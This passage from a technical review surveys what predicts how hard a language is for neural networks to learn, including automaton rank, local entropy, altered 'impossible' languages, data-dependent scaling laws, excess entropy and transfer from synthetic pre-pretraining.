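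Borenstein and colleagues prove that a network can match an automaton exactly only if the network's hidden state has at least as many dimensions as the rank. Strictly, one fewer is sometimes enough, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even with a large enough hidden state, the network can fail, because it must also learn how the automaton moves between states.

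The researchers varied the rank directly. For each random set of states and moves, they made up to eight automata that differed only in their probabilities, by replacing the scores with their closest approximation of a given rank. The evidence on rank is therefore closer to a controlled experiment than the evidence on the other properties.

### What the coefficients show

These are the standardized coefficients, in bits per string. The average excess loss was 8.7 bits for LSTMs and 13.5 for transformers.

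| Property | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4.10 | 2.99 |
| Expected string length | 3.21 | 11.70 |
| Entropy | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Number of states | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Number of symbols | 0.22 (not significant) | 2.10 |
| Number of transitions | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.64 |
| Hidden-state size of the network | −0.63 | −2.76 |

Rank had the largest effect for LSTMs and a substantial one for transformers. The number of states, the closest of these properties to statistical complexity, had little effect once the regression included rank.

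The effect of length is partly built into the measurement. Borenstein and colleagues add up the excess loss over a whole string, so a network that makes the same error on every symbol scores worse on longer strings. Length and entropy also tend to rise together, because a whole string's entropy is the average uncertainty per symbol multiplied by one more than the expected length, and this makes their separate coefficients hard to interpret. If both rose by one standard deviation, the net effect would be 2.33 bits for LSTMs and 3.81 for transformers. The ratio of these effects is close to that of the two networks' average losses, so transformers may be less sensitive to length than their length coefficient of 11.70 suggests.

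The negative coefficient for entropy means that, at a given length, networks matched more random automata more closely. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that a truly random source is trivial to imitate, whereas a less random one has more hidden structure to learn. A forecast that treats higher entropy as greater difficulty would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for these automata.

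The size of a coefficient also depends on how much its property varied, so the number of states might matter more in a sample where it ranged from two to a thousand. Borenstein and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each language, and they say such tuning matters particularly for transformers.

Rank depends on the probabilities in each state but not on how the automaton moves between states. The golden mean and even processes, for example, have the same emission matrix. To distinguish them, a measure must account for how far back a predictor has to look.

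### Local entropy

*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) uses m-local entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m−1 symbols before it. For a source whose statistics don't change over time, this is h_m, the short-context estimate of the entropy rate. The golden mean and even processes have different values of h_m from m = 2 onwards.

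Reversibly reordering the symbols in strings can change their local entropy without changing their total entropy. Flipping a fair coin twice and writing each result twice gives aaaa, aabb, bbaa or bbbb. The second and fourth symbols always match the one before them, and the third matches half the time. Leaving aside the first symbol and the end of the string, a symbol matches the one before it with an average probability of 5/6, so the 2-local entropy is 0.65 bits.

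Moving the symbols in odd positions to the front turns aabb into abab. This rearrangement is reversible, so the whole string still has 2 bits of entropy. But each symbol now matches its predecessor only half of the time, which raises the 2-local entropy to 1 bit.

With two symbols of context, the ranking of the two versions by local entropy reverses. The 3-local entropy is 0.69 bits for the original strings and 0 for the rearranged ones, where every symbol repeats the one two places back. A prediction based on local entropy therefore depends on m.

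Someya and colleagues first applied reversible changes of this kind to about 5 million tokens of English news text. They reversed sentences, moved every other token to the front, shuffled tokens within windows of three to seven, or shuffled all the tokens in a sentence using a fixed order for each sentence length. They trained LSTMs and small transformers on the resulting 124 versions, which all had the same total entropy. The 4-local entropy accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in final loss for both types of network.

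That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 124 versions came from only a few kinds of alteration and are far from independent tests. m-local entropy is also close to the outcome it is used to predict, since it is the lowest loss that a predictor with m−1 symbols of context can reach. If a network has learned mostly short-range patterns from limited data, its loss will follow local entropy.

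Someya and colleagues estimated the entropies by counting short sequences in the text. They checked the method on automata with alphabets of 32 or 48 symbols and found an average error of about 1.5 per cent at m = 4. English has a far larger vocabulary, so most four-word sequences are rare and the error is probably higher.

Their second experiment avoided this problem by using 225 random automata with 16 to 32 states and 32 to 64 symbols, for which they could calculate local entropy exactly. They divided the automata into nine groups by number of states and symbols. Within these groups, the correlation between 4-local entropy and excess loss per symbol ranged from 0.12 to 0.70 for LSTMs and from 0.39 to 0.85 for transformers. Even the highest correlations account for only about half of the variation in excess loss for LSTMs and 72 per cent for transformers.

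The result seems to conflict with Borenstein and colleagues' finding that higher entropy goes with lower excess loss. But m-local entropy includes both the randomness that remains even with unlimited context and the uncertainty that a longer context would remove. Only the second part gives the network long-range structure to learn. A regression that included both m-local entropy and the entropy rate would show whether this distinction explains the difference.

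### "Impossible" languages

Linguists had already begun to alter English in response to a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that languages no human could acquire are as easy for language models to learn as real ones. *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out that such a language can still pose a well-defined problem that a network could in principle solve.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by training GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on altered versions of an English corpus called BabyLM. Some versions shuffled or reversed the tokens. Others moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to four tokens or four words after the verb. The researchers compared the versions by perplexity, 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a lower value means better prediction. The networks learned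 ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Perplexity was highest when every sentence had its own random order, and next highest for the fixed shuffles.

The comparison with random shuffling is unfair because the shuffle adds randomness that no network could predict. A random order of ten different words has log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits of entropy, or about 2.2 bits per word. Much of the rise in perplexity could therefore come from an increase in the lowest achievable loss. The fixed shuffles don't have this problem because they are reversible.

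Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, found another confound. The counting version puts the marker four words after the verb, while the control puts it directly after the verb, so the difference in difficulty could come from distance rather than counting. Hunter proposes a fairer control that puts the marker at the end of the verb's object ("He clean his very messy bookshelf S"), which also separates the marker from the verb but follows the structure of the sentence.

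*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the languages that are hard for networks to learn are simply more complex or more random, and that networks easily learn others that humans can't. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages is arbitrary because it doesn't quantify the differences between them. Local entropy could quantify those differences.

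### Does local entropy explain the rankings?

The measure correctly ranks reversible changes to whole sentences by how hard they make the language to learn. Someya and colleagues repeated their experiment on BabyLM. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much GPT-2's perplexity rose on altered versions of the same corpus.

| Alteration | 4-local entropy | Rise in perplexity |
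|---|---|---|
| None | 2.69 | – |
| Full reversal | 2.78 | 1% |
| Alternate tokens moved | 3.36 | 30% |
| Fixed shuffle of whole sentences | 3.59 | 58% |

The 4-local entropy measure is less successful with the verb markers. Moving the marker by four tokens raised perplexity by 8 per cent, and moving it by four words raised perplexity by 33 per cent. In both cases the verb lies outside the measure's three tokens of context, so the measure does not explain such a large difference.

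Results from other languages are mixed. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The network learned the real language more easily in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. The real language was easier than the version with neighbouring words swapped in eight of nine cases. But full reversal and swapping just the first and third words each produced a version that was easier than the real language in seven of nine. Local entropy would roughly predict these results, since reversal and a single swap disturb local patterns very little. However, it would also predict that the real language's advantage would be clearest against a fixed shuffle of whole sentences, and it wasn't. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokenizer and training schedule from Kallini and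 colleagues, which could account for some of the disagreement.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a conflicting result on reversal. GPT-2 small had a final loss of 0.83 on natural English and 1.81 on reversed English. Local entropy wouldn't predict a gap that large, but the comparison uses only one training run per language.

McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test. They built languages from streams that use an alphabet of six symbols, arranged in groups of three, where the first symbol of each group is random and determines the other two. They wrote the streams one after another in a control text and interleaved them in the altered text, so that consecutive symbols of a group were k+1 positions apart. Any k+1 neighbouring symbols in the altered text look completely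 random, with about 2.58 bits of uncertainty each, even though both texts have an entropy of only about 0.86 bits per symbol.

GPT-2 came within 1 per cent of the lowest possible loss for every k from 1 to 8. It took longer on the interleaved texts, and the delay generally grew with k. For a long stretch of training, its predictions were no better than random guesses. In this setting, local entropy predicted the speed of learning but not the final loss.

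Someya and colleagues may have found an effect on final loss because their networks had much less data and a far more complicated language to learn. Another possible reason, suggested by McInnerney and colleagues, is that natural text contains many more short dependencies than long ones, so networks get less training on the long ones. In the languages McInnerney and colleagues used, all dependencies in a text had the same length.

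The effect also depends on the type of network. DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides, learned the interleaved and control texts at about the same speed. McInnerney and colleagues think the difficulty may come from predicting text in order, but DeBERTa also encodes positions differently from GPT-2, which could explain the result too. A measure of the data alone would give the same forecast for both networks.

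Larger models are less sensitive to most of the alterations. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The fixed shuffle raised perplexity by 22 per cent for the smallest model and 17 per cent for the largest, while moving alternate tokens raised it by 13 and 10 per cent. Random shuffling had a larger effect on the largest model, raising perplexity by 39 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the smallest. This is expected if better models get closer to the lowest achievable perplexity, which random shuffling increases. The models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so the experiment measures how well they adapt to altered English, not how hard the altered languages would be to learn from scratch.

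### Learning difficulty and internal structure

The studies in this section predict how well or how fast a network learns a source, but learning performance doesn't determine what the network represents internally. The automata are too simple to test most of the predictions about geometry. Because they are deterministic, an observer who knows the starting state always knows the current one, so there are no fractals of uncertain beliefs.

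The automata had at most 32 states, and the networks were tiny compared with current language models. Neither regression study included a property specific to one architecture, such as whether a language has a C-RASP program. Such a property might explain some of the differences between LSTMs and transformers. The studies also didn't use their fitted lines to predict the loss on held-out sources.

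A model's perplexity on an altered language doesn't always reflect how well it learns the language's structure. Kallini and colleagues probed their networks for information about how words group into phrases and found minimal differences between them, even though perplexity varied widely. *Anything Goes?* (2025), which covers 12 languages from four families, found the opposite pattern when it changed the order of words within noun phrases. GPT-2's perplexity didn't distinguish the orders that occur in human languages from those that don't, but its scores on a generalization test did.

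## Measurements on natural text: predicting how loss falls with scale

Researchers can't calculate the lowest possible loss on natural text, but they can measure how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Several studies have tried to predict the shape of the loss curve from statistics of the text.

### The scaling-law formula

The standard formula has one term for parameters and one for data. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

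loss(N, D) = L∞ + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which in principle is the entropy of the text given as much context as the model can use. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as much data cuts the third term in half.

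Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted this formula to 117 models trained on computer code:

loss(N, D) = 0.219 + 534 / N^0.485 + 76.1 / D^0.298

They then trained a model with 2.27 billion parameters on 341 billion tokens, more data than any of the 117 had. For this model the second term is 0.015 and the third is 0.028, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.262. The measured loss was 0.254.

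The formula also shows how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a larger model must be trained on less data. The best N is proportional to the budget raised to the power b/(a + b), and the best D is proportional to the budget raised to the power a/(a + b). Hoffmann and colleagues found that for web text, N and D should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

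A fitted L∞ is not a reliable measurement of the entropy rate, because it describes a limit that no training run reaches. Luo and colleagues found a floor of 0.219 with the standard formula. They also fitted a more flexible formula, which had a slightly lower average error (0.82 per cent, compared with 1.03 per cent) and implies that the loss can eventually fall to zero.

### Predicting the constants from compressibility

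Researchers normally have to train many models to find these constants. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) tries to predict them from how much the compression program gzip shrinks the data.

Pandey generated six datasets from probabilistic context-free grammars. Such a grammar builds sentences by repeatedly replacing a category with a string of words and categories, chosen at random from several options. The simplest grammar had 3 categories, 20 words and up to 2 options per category, and the most complex had 100 categories, 2,000 words and up to 100 options. The datasets' gzip ratio (compressed size divided by original size) rose from 0.11 to 0.61. For each dataset, Pandey trained transformers of six sizes, from 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens.

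Pandey reports fitted constants for five datasets:

| gzip ratio | a (parameters) | b (data) | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.053 | 1.307 | −0.734 |
| 0.23 | 0.881 | 1.064 | −0.262 |
| 0.32 | 0.930 | 0.597 | −1.446 |
| 0.45 | 0.882 | 0.596 | −1,693.171 |
| 0.60 | 0.559 | 0.140 | 1.174 |

Linear regressions on the gzip ratio give

a ≈ 1.16 − 0.87 × ratio

b ≈ 1.55 − 2.34 × ratio

Both slopes are statistically significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.008), as are the slopes for A and B. Because b falls faster than a as data becomes less compressible, more of the budget should go to data. With ten times the budget, the best model for the most compressible dataset in the table has 3.6 times as many parameters and trains on 2.8 times as many tokens. For the least compressible dataset, it has 1.6 times as many parameters and trains on 6.3 times as many tokens.

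Pandey also tested whether vocabulary size could explain the pattern, using four grammars that all had 300 words. The pattern persisted. The constants hardly changed across three grammars with different rules but similar gzip ratios.

The fits are unstable, however. Loss can't be negative, but four of the five values of L∞ are, and one is −1,693. The regression line that Pandey reports for L∞ matches the data with that dataset left out. The line for b reaches zero at a ratio of 0.66, just beyond the least compressible dataset, which would mean that more data no longer helps. Pandey acknowledges that the results come only from synthetic grammars, that gzip misses some features of data that affect scaling, and that other compressors and measures haven't been tested.

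Pandey fitted these lines after training, but they led to a forecast that the best models of code should have more parameters per training token, because code compresses better than natural language. Some earlier studies had found a slight tendency in this direction. Luo and colleagues found the opposite when they split one large budget between parameters and tokens in three ways. The loss was 0.2568 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 at 150 and 0.2585 at 424, so the best of the three ratios was far above the usual one for web text. They suggest that code is very repetitive, so a model learns the common patterns early and then needs a huge number of tokens to encounter anything new.

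Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models, each on one of seven programming languages. Python had the highest L∞, which suggests it is the least predictable of the seven, but it also had the largest exponents. In Pandey's regressions, by contrast, less compressible data has smaller exponents. Both code studies count against the forecast, but neither tests the regression directly because neither measured gzip ratios.

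The best ratio of training tokens to parameters may hardly vary between different selections of web text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every selection method tested, on two large collections of text.

A more basic problem is that gzip uses a Lempel–Ziv method, which can fail to distinguish text with long-range structure from the output of a much simpler source. According to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), Lempel–Ziv estimates of the information shared by neighbouring blocks of text grow roughly as a power of block length, both for natural language and for sources with a fixed number of unknown parameters. The true growth for sources of the second kind is only logarithmic.

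### Deriving the data exponent from two statistics

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent b from two measured properties of a text, without fitting anything to the curve of loss against data.

The first property is how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. For each distance n, a matrix records how much more or less often the second token in every possible pair appears n places after the first than it would by chance. The matrix's largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it and falls roughly as n^−β.

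The second is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. If h_n is the entropy of the next token given about n tokens of context, and h is the entropy rate, then

h_n − h is proportional to n^−γ

The derivation has three steps:

1. A network can use a correlation only if the training data distinguishes it from chance. With D tokens of data, the random error in a measured correlation is proportional to 1/√D. A correlation at distance n therefore becomes detectable once n^−β exceeds a constant times 1/√D.
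2. Solving for n gives the longest distance at which correlations are detectable. This distance, n*, grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. A network that makes full use of the last n* tokens and ignores everything earlier has a loss close to the entropy at that context length. Its loss above h is proportional to (n*)^−γ, which is D^(−γ/(2β)).

The data exponent is therefore

b = γ / (2β)

The third step assumes that a network quickly learns to use the tokens within the distance n* well. If its errors in using them shrank too slowly, those errors would dominate the loss and make the exponent smaller. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on a transformer similar to GPT-2, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and found that the errors shrank fast enough. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that only count short sequences. The formula uses only properties of the text, but it applies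 only to certain kinds of network.

### Predicted and observed exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated. The measured values give

TinyStories: b = 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185

WikiText: b = 0.265 / (2 × 0.94) ≈ 0.141

On TinyStories, ten times more data should make n* about 3.7 times longer and reduce the part of the loss above h by 35 per cent. On WikiText, the same increase in data should reduce that part by 28 per cent.

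The observed exponents come from training transformers with several context lengths on different amounts of data, taking the lowest loss at each amount, and fitting a line to those losses on logarithmic axes.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (decay of entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (decay of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted b | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
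| Observed b, five smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Observed b, all datasets in the fit | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

The predicted ranges are one standard error either side of the estimate, and the observed ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The two agree well on WikiText, although the predicted range is wide. On TinyStories, the observed exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger datasets, until its range barely overlaps with the predicted one. Under the theory, the exponent should depart from the prediction once n* approaches the longest context a model can take.

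The slopes also looked compatible with the prediction when each architecture was considered separately. The architectures were GPT-2-style transformers with two kinds of position encoding, trained on both corpora, and a transformer modelled on Meta's LLaMA, trained on TinyStories.

A stricter test uses a separate learning curve for each context length. If the theory is right, multiplying the loss at context length n by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) should make all these curves coincide. The curves for the GPT-2-style transformers approximately coincided. Those for the LLaMA-style transformer coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured value of 0.88. A β of 0.65 would give b = 0.25, well above the predicted slope that the same model's overall loss curve appeared to follow. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

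The prediction needs both β and γ, but only β can be calculated from the text alone, by counting pairs of tokens. Counting can't provide h_n for long contexts, because most long sequences never occur twice, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of networks trained on the largest datasets. The values agreed across transformers, a recurrent design called Mamba, and a method that looks up matching passages, so γ seems to be a property of the text. But forecasting the loss for a new corpus would require at least one well-trained model.

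The estimates also depend on the fitting range. The WikiText value of γ comes from the first three context lengths, and β comes from distances of up to 32 tokens, because correlations decay differently beyond that. The fits also use the loss without subtracting the entropy rate h, which is reasonable only if h is negligible over the range studied.

The theory gives b but not a, B or L∞, so it can't forecast the loss of a particular model. In the experiments, n* reached only a few tens of tokens. Current models can take more than 100,000 tokens of context, and nobody yet knows whether the same exponents hold at that scale.

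### When excess entropy is infinite

The second statistic also determines the excess entropy E, the sum of h_n − h over all context lengths n. If the terms fall as n^−γ, the sum is finite only when γ is greater than 1. When γ = 1, it grows logarithmically with n, as it does for a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters. When γ is less than 1, it grows as n^(1−γ). With the TinyStories value of γ = 0.325, doubling the length of a passage multiplies its excess entropy by about 1.6.

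*On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* points out that E would be infinite if text followed such a law at every length. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states could then generate the text, and the statistical complexity C would also be infinite, since C is never smaller than E.

The idea that language behaves this way is called Hilberg's hypothesis. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) recounts how the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Claude Shannon's estimates for English on logarithmic axes in 1990. About a dozen points lay close to a straight line, and Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of n characters grows roughly as √n, which would make the entropy rate zero. Later researchers mostly test a weaker version, in which the entropy is hn plus a term that grows as a power of n.

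A source can have infinite excess entropy without complicated grammar. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) illustrates this with the Santa Fe process, which draws on an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each settled once by a coin flip. At each step, the source picks a fact at random and states its number and its answer. Some facts come up often and others very rarely, following a power law like the one for word frequencies. The answer gives one bit of information the first time a fact appears and none after that. Since there are always more facts to come across, E is infinite.

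Dębowski also derives a limit on scaling from Hilberg's hypothesis. If the excess entropy grows as n^g, then under certain assumptions the data exponent b can't exceed 1 − g, the rate Bialek and colleagues calculated for an ideal learner. This limit is γ in the notation of Cagnetta and colleagues. For TinyStories it is 0.325, while their formula predicts an exponent of 0.185. A network whose loss follows their formula improves more slowly than an ideal learner whenever β is above 1/2, because it can't use distant tokens until it has enough data to detect the correlations.

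For g = 0.8, the limit is 0.2. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.095 for language models, less than half the limit. Dębowski notes that estimates of the exponents vary so much between experiments that a theory of the text alone probably can't explain them all.

### Long-range structure in measured text

Estimates of the growth exponent g depend on the method and the length of text. Dębowski used a compression method called prediction by partial matching and reports a value of about 0.8, which was stable across very different languages. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, instead used LLaMA 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. They compared the probability the model gave to the second part of a passage with and without the first part. The average gain in log-probability estimates the mutual information between the two parts.

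| Source of the estimate | Text | Growth exponent g |
|---|---|---|
| Hilberg, from human guessing | English, up to 100 characters | About 0.5 |
| Compression, reported by Dębowski | Large corpora in several languages | About 0.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Books and Wikipedia, up to thousands of tokens | About 0.6–0.83 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues (1 − γ) | TinyStories, tens of tokens | 0.68 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues (1 − γ) | WikiText, first few tokens | 0.74 |

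All these values are between 0 and 1, which supports power-law growth over the lengths measured. An imperfect compressor tends to inflate the exponent, while Chen and colleagues think their method underestimates it because language models don't fully use long contexts.

Correlations between pairs of tokens can't replace these measurements. Chen and colleagues describe a source that picks one token at random and repeats it forever. Any two tokens are perfectly correlated at any distance, but two halves of a passage never share more information than that single token contains. They also constructed two families of random sequences in which pairwise correlations decay identically, but the information shared by the two halves grows as a power of length in one family and logarithmically in the other. For the same reason, β alone couldn't predict the data exponent.

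Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the losses of four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters at much longer contexts. On a large sample of web pages, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, but on poetry it appeared to level off. They also measured correlations without a language model, by counting pairs of characters. On the web pages, the mutual information between two characters fell slowly, as the distance between them raised to the power −0.12, and remained measurable across thousands of characters.

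The decline at long contexts was much slower than expected from short contexts. This is a problem for extending the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues to large datasets, because they measured γ over tens of tokens at most. If γ is smaller at long range and β stays the same, b should fall as datasets grow.

The decline in entropy also has more than one possible explanation, so it doesn't by itself determine what a network has to represent. Scheibner and colleagues consider that distant characters might depend on each other directly, or that a longer context might help a model identify something that stays the same throughout a document, such as its topic. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) accounts for the same measurements by assuming that a predictor gradually becomes more certain about the grammar behind a text.

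### What models with the same loss can differ in

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to tell what a model has learned, because the loss is an average over many tokens. Suppose predicting one token in 10,000 requires a particular skill, and learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on each of those tokens falls by about 3.2 bits, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0003 bits. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation could lower the average by the same amount.

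Real models can differ in how well they predict text with little context, yet perform about equally well with more. Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues compared had almost identical losses with more than 1,000 characters of context, but considerably different losses with fewer than 100. Chen and colleagues tested a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a 790-million-parameter Mamba model on books. Mamba predicted better near the start of a passage, but the two performed about equally well later on.

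Chen and colleagues trace such differences to memory. Mamba, like other recurrent networks, has a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the text. They prove that a model can capture all of the mutual information between the two halves of a passage only if its memory grows at least as fast as that information. With a growth exponent of 0.7, a text ten times longer requires about five times as much memory. This statistic of the text thus predicts how much the network must store, but not which facts or rules it stores.

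Models can also reach the same loss at different stages of learning. Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through training and found that its loss with short contexts soon settled near its final value, while its loss with long contexts fell much more slowly. A small model that has finished learning local patterns could therefore have the same average loss as a larger one that is still learning to use long contexts.

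A scaling law describes loss on text similar to the training data, so it can't distinguish two models that disagree only on unfamiliar inputs.

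## Transfer experiments: training on synthetic data of graded complexity

Researchers can learn more about a model from transfer experiments than from its loss alone. They first train a network on synthetic data whose complexity they can measure or choose, such as strings of brackets or patterns of black and white cells, and then train it on something different, such as chess games or English text. The synthetic data contains no words or facts, so any benefit in the second stage must come from structure the network learned or from a side effect of the extra training.

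Controls help tell these apart. Researchers can train the first stage on random symbols instead, and if that works just as well, the structure of the synthetic data doesn't matter. They can also use ordinary text, to test whether the synthetic data has any advantage over it. Another option is to freeze most of the network after the first stage, so that it has to handle the second task with what it has already learned.

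### Elementary cellular automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used elementary cellular automata as their synthetic data. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

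The number of a rule comes from reading its eight outputs as a binary number. These are the outputs of rule 150, since 10010110 is 150 in binary:

| Current pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New middle cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new value is 1 whenever the pattern contains an odd number of 1s. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces these rows:

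| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0001000 |
| 1 | 0011100 |
| 2 | 0101010 |
| 3 | 1101011 |

In step 2, for example, the middle cell is 1 because its pattern in step 1 was 111. The cell to its left is 0 because its pattern was 011.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes according to what they do to a random starting row.

| Class | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | All cells become the same | Rule 168 |
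| II | The rows settle into a simple repeating pattern | Rule 179 |
| III | The rows stay chaotic | Rule 150 |
| IV | Complex structures form and interact | Rule 110 |

Rule 110 can in principle carry out any computation. But every rule takes only eight bits to write down, and an observer who sees a whole row can always work out the next one exactly. To grade the rules by complexity, researchers therefore have to measure the patterns those rules produce.

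### The edge-of-chaos experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 models on individual rules. Each model received up to 60 successive rows of 100 cells and learned to predict the next row, or the row five steps ahead. The researchers then froze each model's layers and trained only new input and output layers for each test task.

In the easy reasoning task, the model had to predict how coloured squares would change colour in a fixed order. In the hard one, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The other two tasks were to predict the next move in chess games between strong players and the best move in Nim, a game in which players remove objects from heaps. For chess, the score was the final accuracy. For the other three tasks, it was the speed of learning, which was 1 divided by the number of training rounds needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy (20 per cent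 for Nim).

The main predictor was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct substrings in the data and is higher for data that is harder to compress. It correlated with the score on every task.

| Task | Correlation (r) | p-value | Share of variation (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | 0.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 54% |
| Hard reasoning | 0.39 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Chess | 0.44 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Nim | 0.63 | 0.000003 | 40% |

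The trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity explains less than half of the variation on the hard reasoning and chess tasks. Judging from the correlation and p-value for chess, that comparison included only about 34 models. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern with three other measures of complexity.

Models trained on rows in a shuffled order learned the easy task much more slowly, and some never reached 80 per cent. Shuffling keeps the patterns within each row but removes the rule that connects the rows, so the benefit depended on how the rows developed over time.

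### A peak read off afterwards

Three chaotic rules, 105, 146 and 150, broke the trend. Models trained on them did poorly on the hard reasoning task and on chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data is moderately complex, so that it can still be predicted, but only with difficulty.

The researchers had predicted only that complex rules would lead to better performance than simple ones. The idea that computation is richest between order and chaos goes back to Christopher Langton's work in 1990, but they didn't specify beforehand where performance would start to fall. They also didn't test for a peak statistically, and a positive correlation is evidence only of a rising trend.

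The three exceptions are also closely related. Rule 105 gives the opposite output to rule 150 for every pattern, and rule 146 differs from rule 150 only for the pattern 010. All three compute parity or something close to it, so they could share a problem that has little to do with chaos. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chaotic data may be too random to predict, but a model that sees a whole row can calculate the next one exactly, except for cells at the edges of its view. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses rules 15, 30 and 54 to examine a different question, whether data looks random to a particular learner.

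Training time may also confound the lower end of the trend. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that networks needed more data to converge on more complex rules. They stopped training when a model no longer improved on validation data, so the models for simple rules probably trained for less time. A Class I rule also soon produces identical rows, which leave a network with almost nothing to learn.

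Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention. Models trained on more complex rules attended more to the last ten rows (r = 0.66), even though the current row is enough to calculate the next one. The researchers conjecture that these models learned a more sophisticated solution, which they could reuse for reasoning. But the test tasks are also sequences in which recent items matter, so frozen layers that already gather information from recent positions could help without any capacity for reasoning. One could check this by building the same attention pattern into an untrained network and seeing whether it performs as well.

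### Pre-pretraining on formal languages

Pre-pretraining is a short stage of training on synthetic data before a language model's normal training on text (pretraining). All the network's parameters can still change during pretraining. In an important forerunner, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky (2023) found that context-sensitive languages transferred best to natural language. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, point out that transformers can't learn every context-sensitive language, so a language's level in the Chomsky hierarchy can't fully explain how well it transfers.

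Hu and colleagues proposed that a useful language should have hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and be computable by a transformer, which they define as having a C-RASP program. They tested this with three bracket languages and a copying language. One bracket language requires several types of bracket to nest properly, as in ([{}]), while another lets them cross, as in ([{])}. The crossing language is easier for a transformer because it only requires a separate count for each type, whereas proper nesting also requires remembering the order in which the brackets opened. Ten open brackets of two types can have 1,024 different orders but only 11 different pairs of counts.

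The researchers pre-pretrained transformers with 160 million parameters, then trained them on about 665 million tokens of web text. These are some of the results:

| First stage | Hierarchical | Has a C-RASP program | Final loss on text | Text tokens saved per first-stage token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | Yes | Yes | 3.760 | 3.0 |
| Several types, nested | Yes | No | 3.743 | 3.6 |
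| Several types, crossing | Yes | Yes | 3.741 | 7.2 |
| Copying, as in 123123 | No | No | 3.792 | −0.3 |
| Random integers | – | – | 3.798 | −6.0 |
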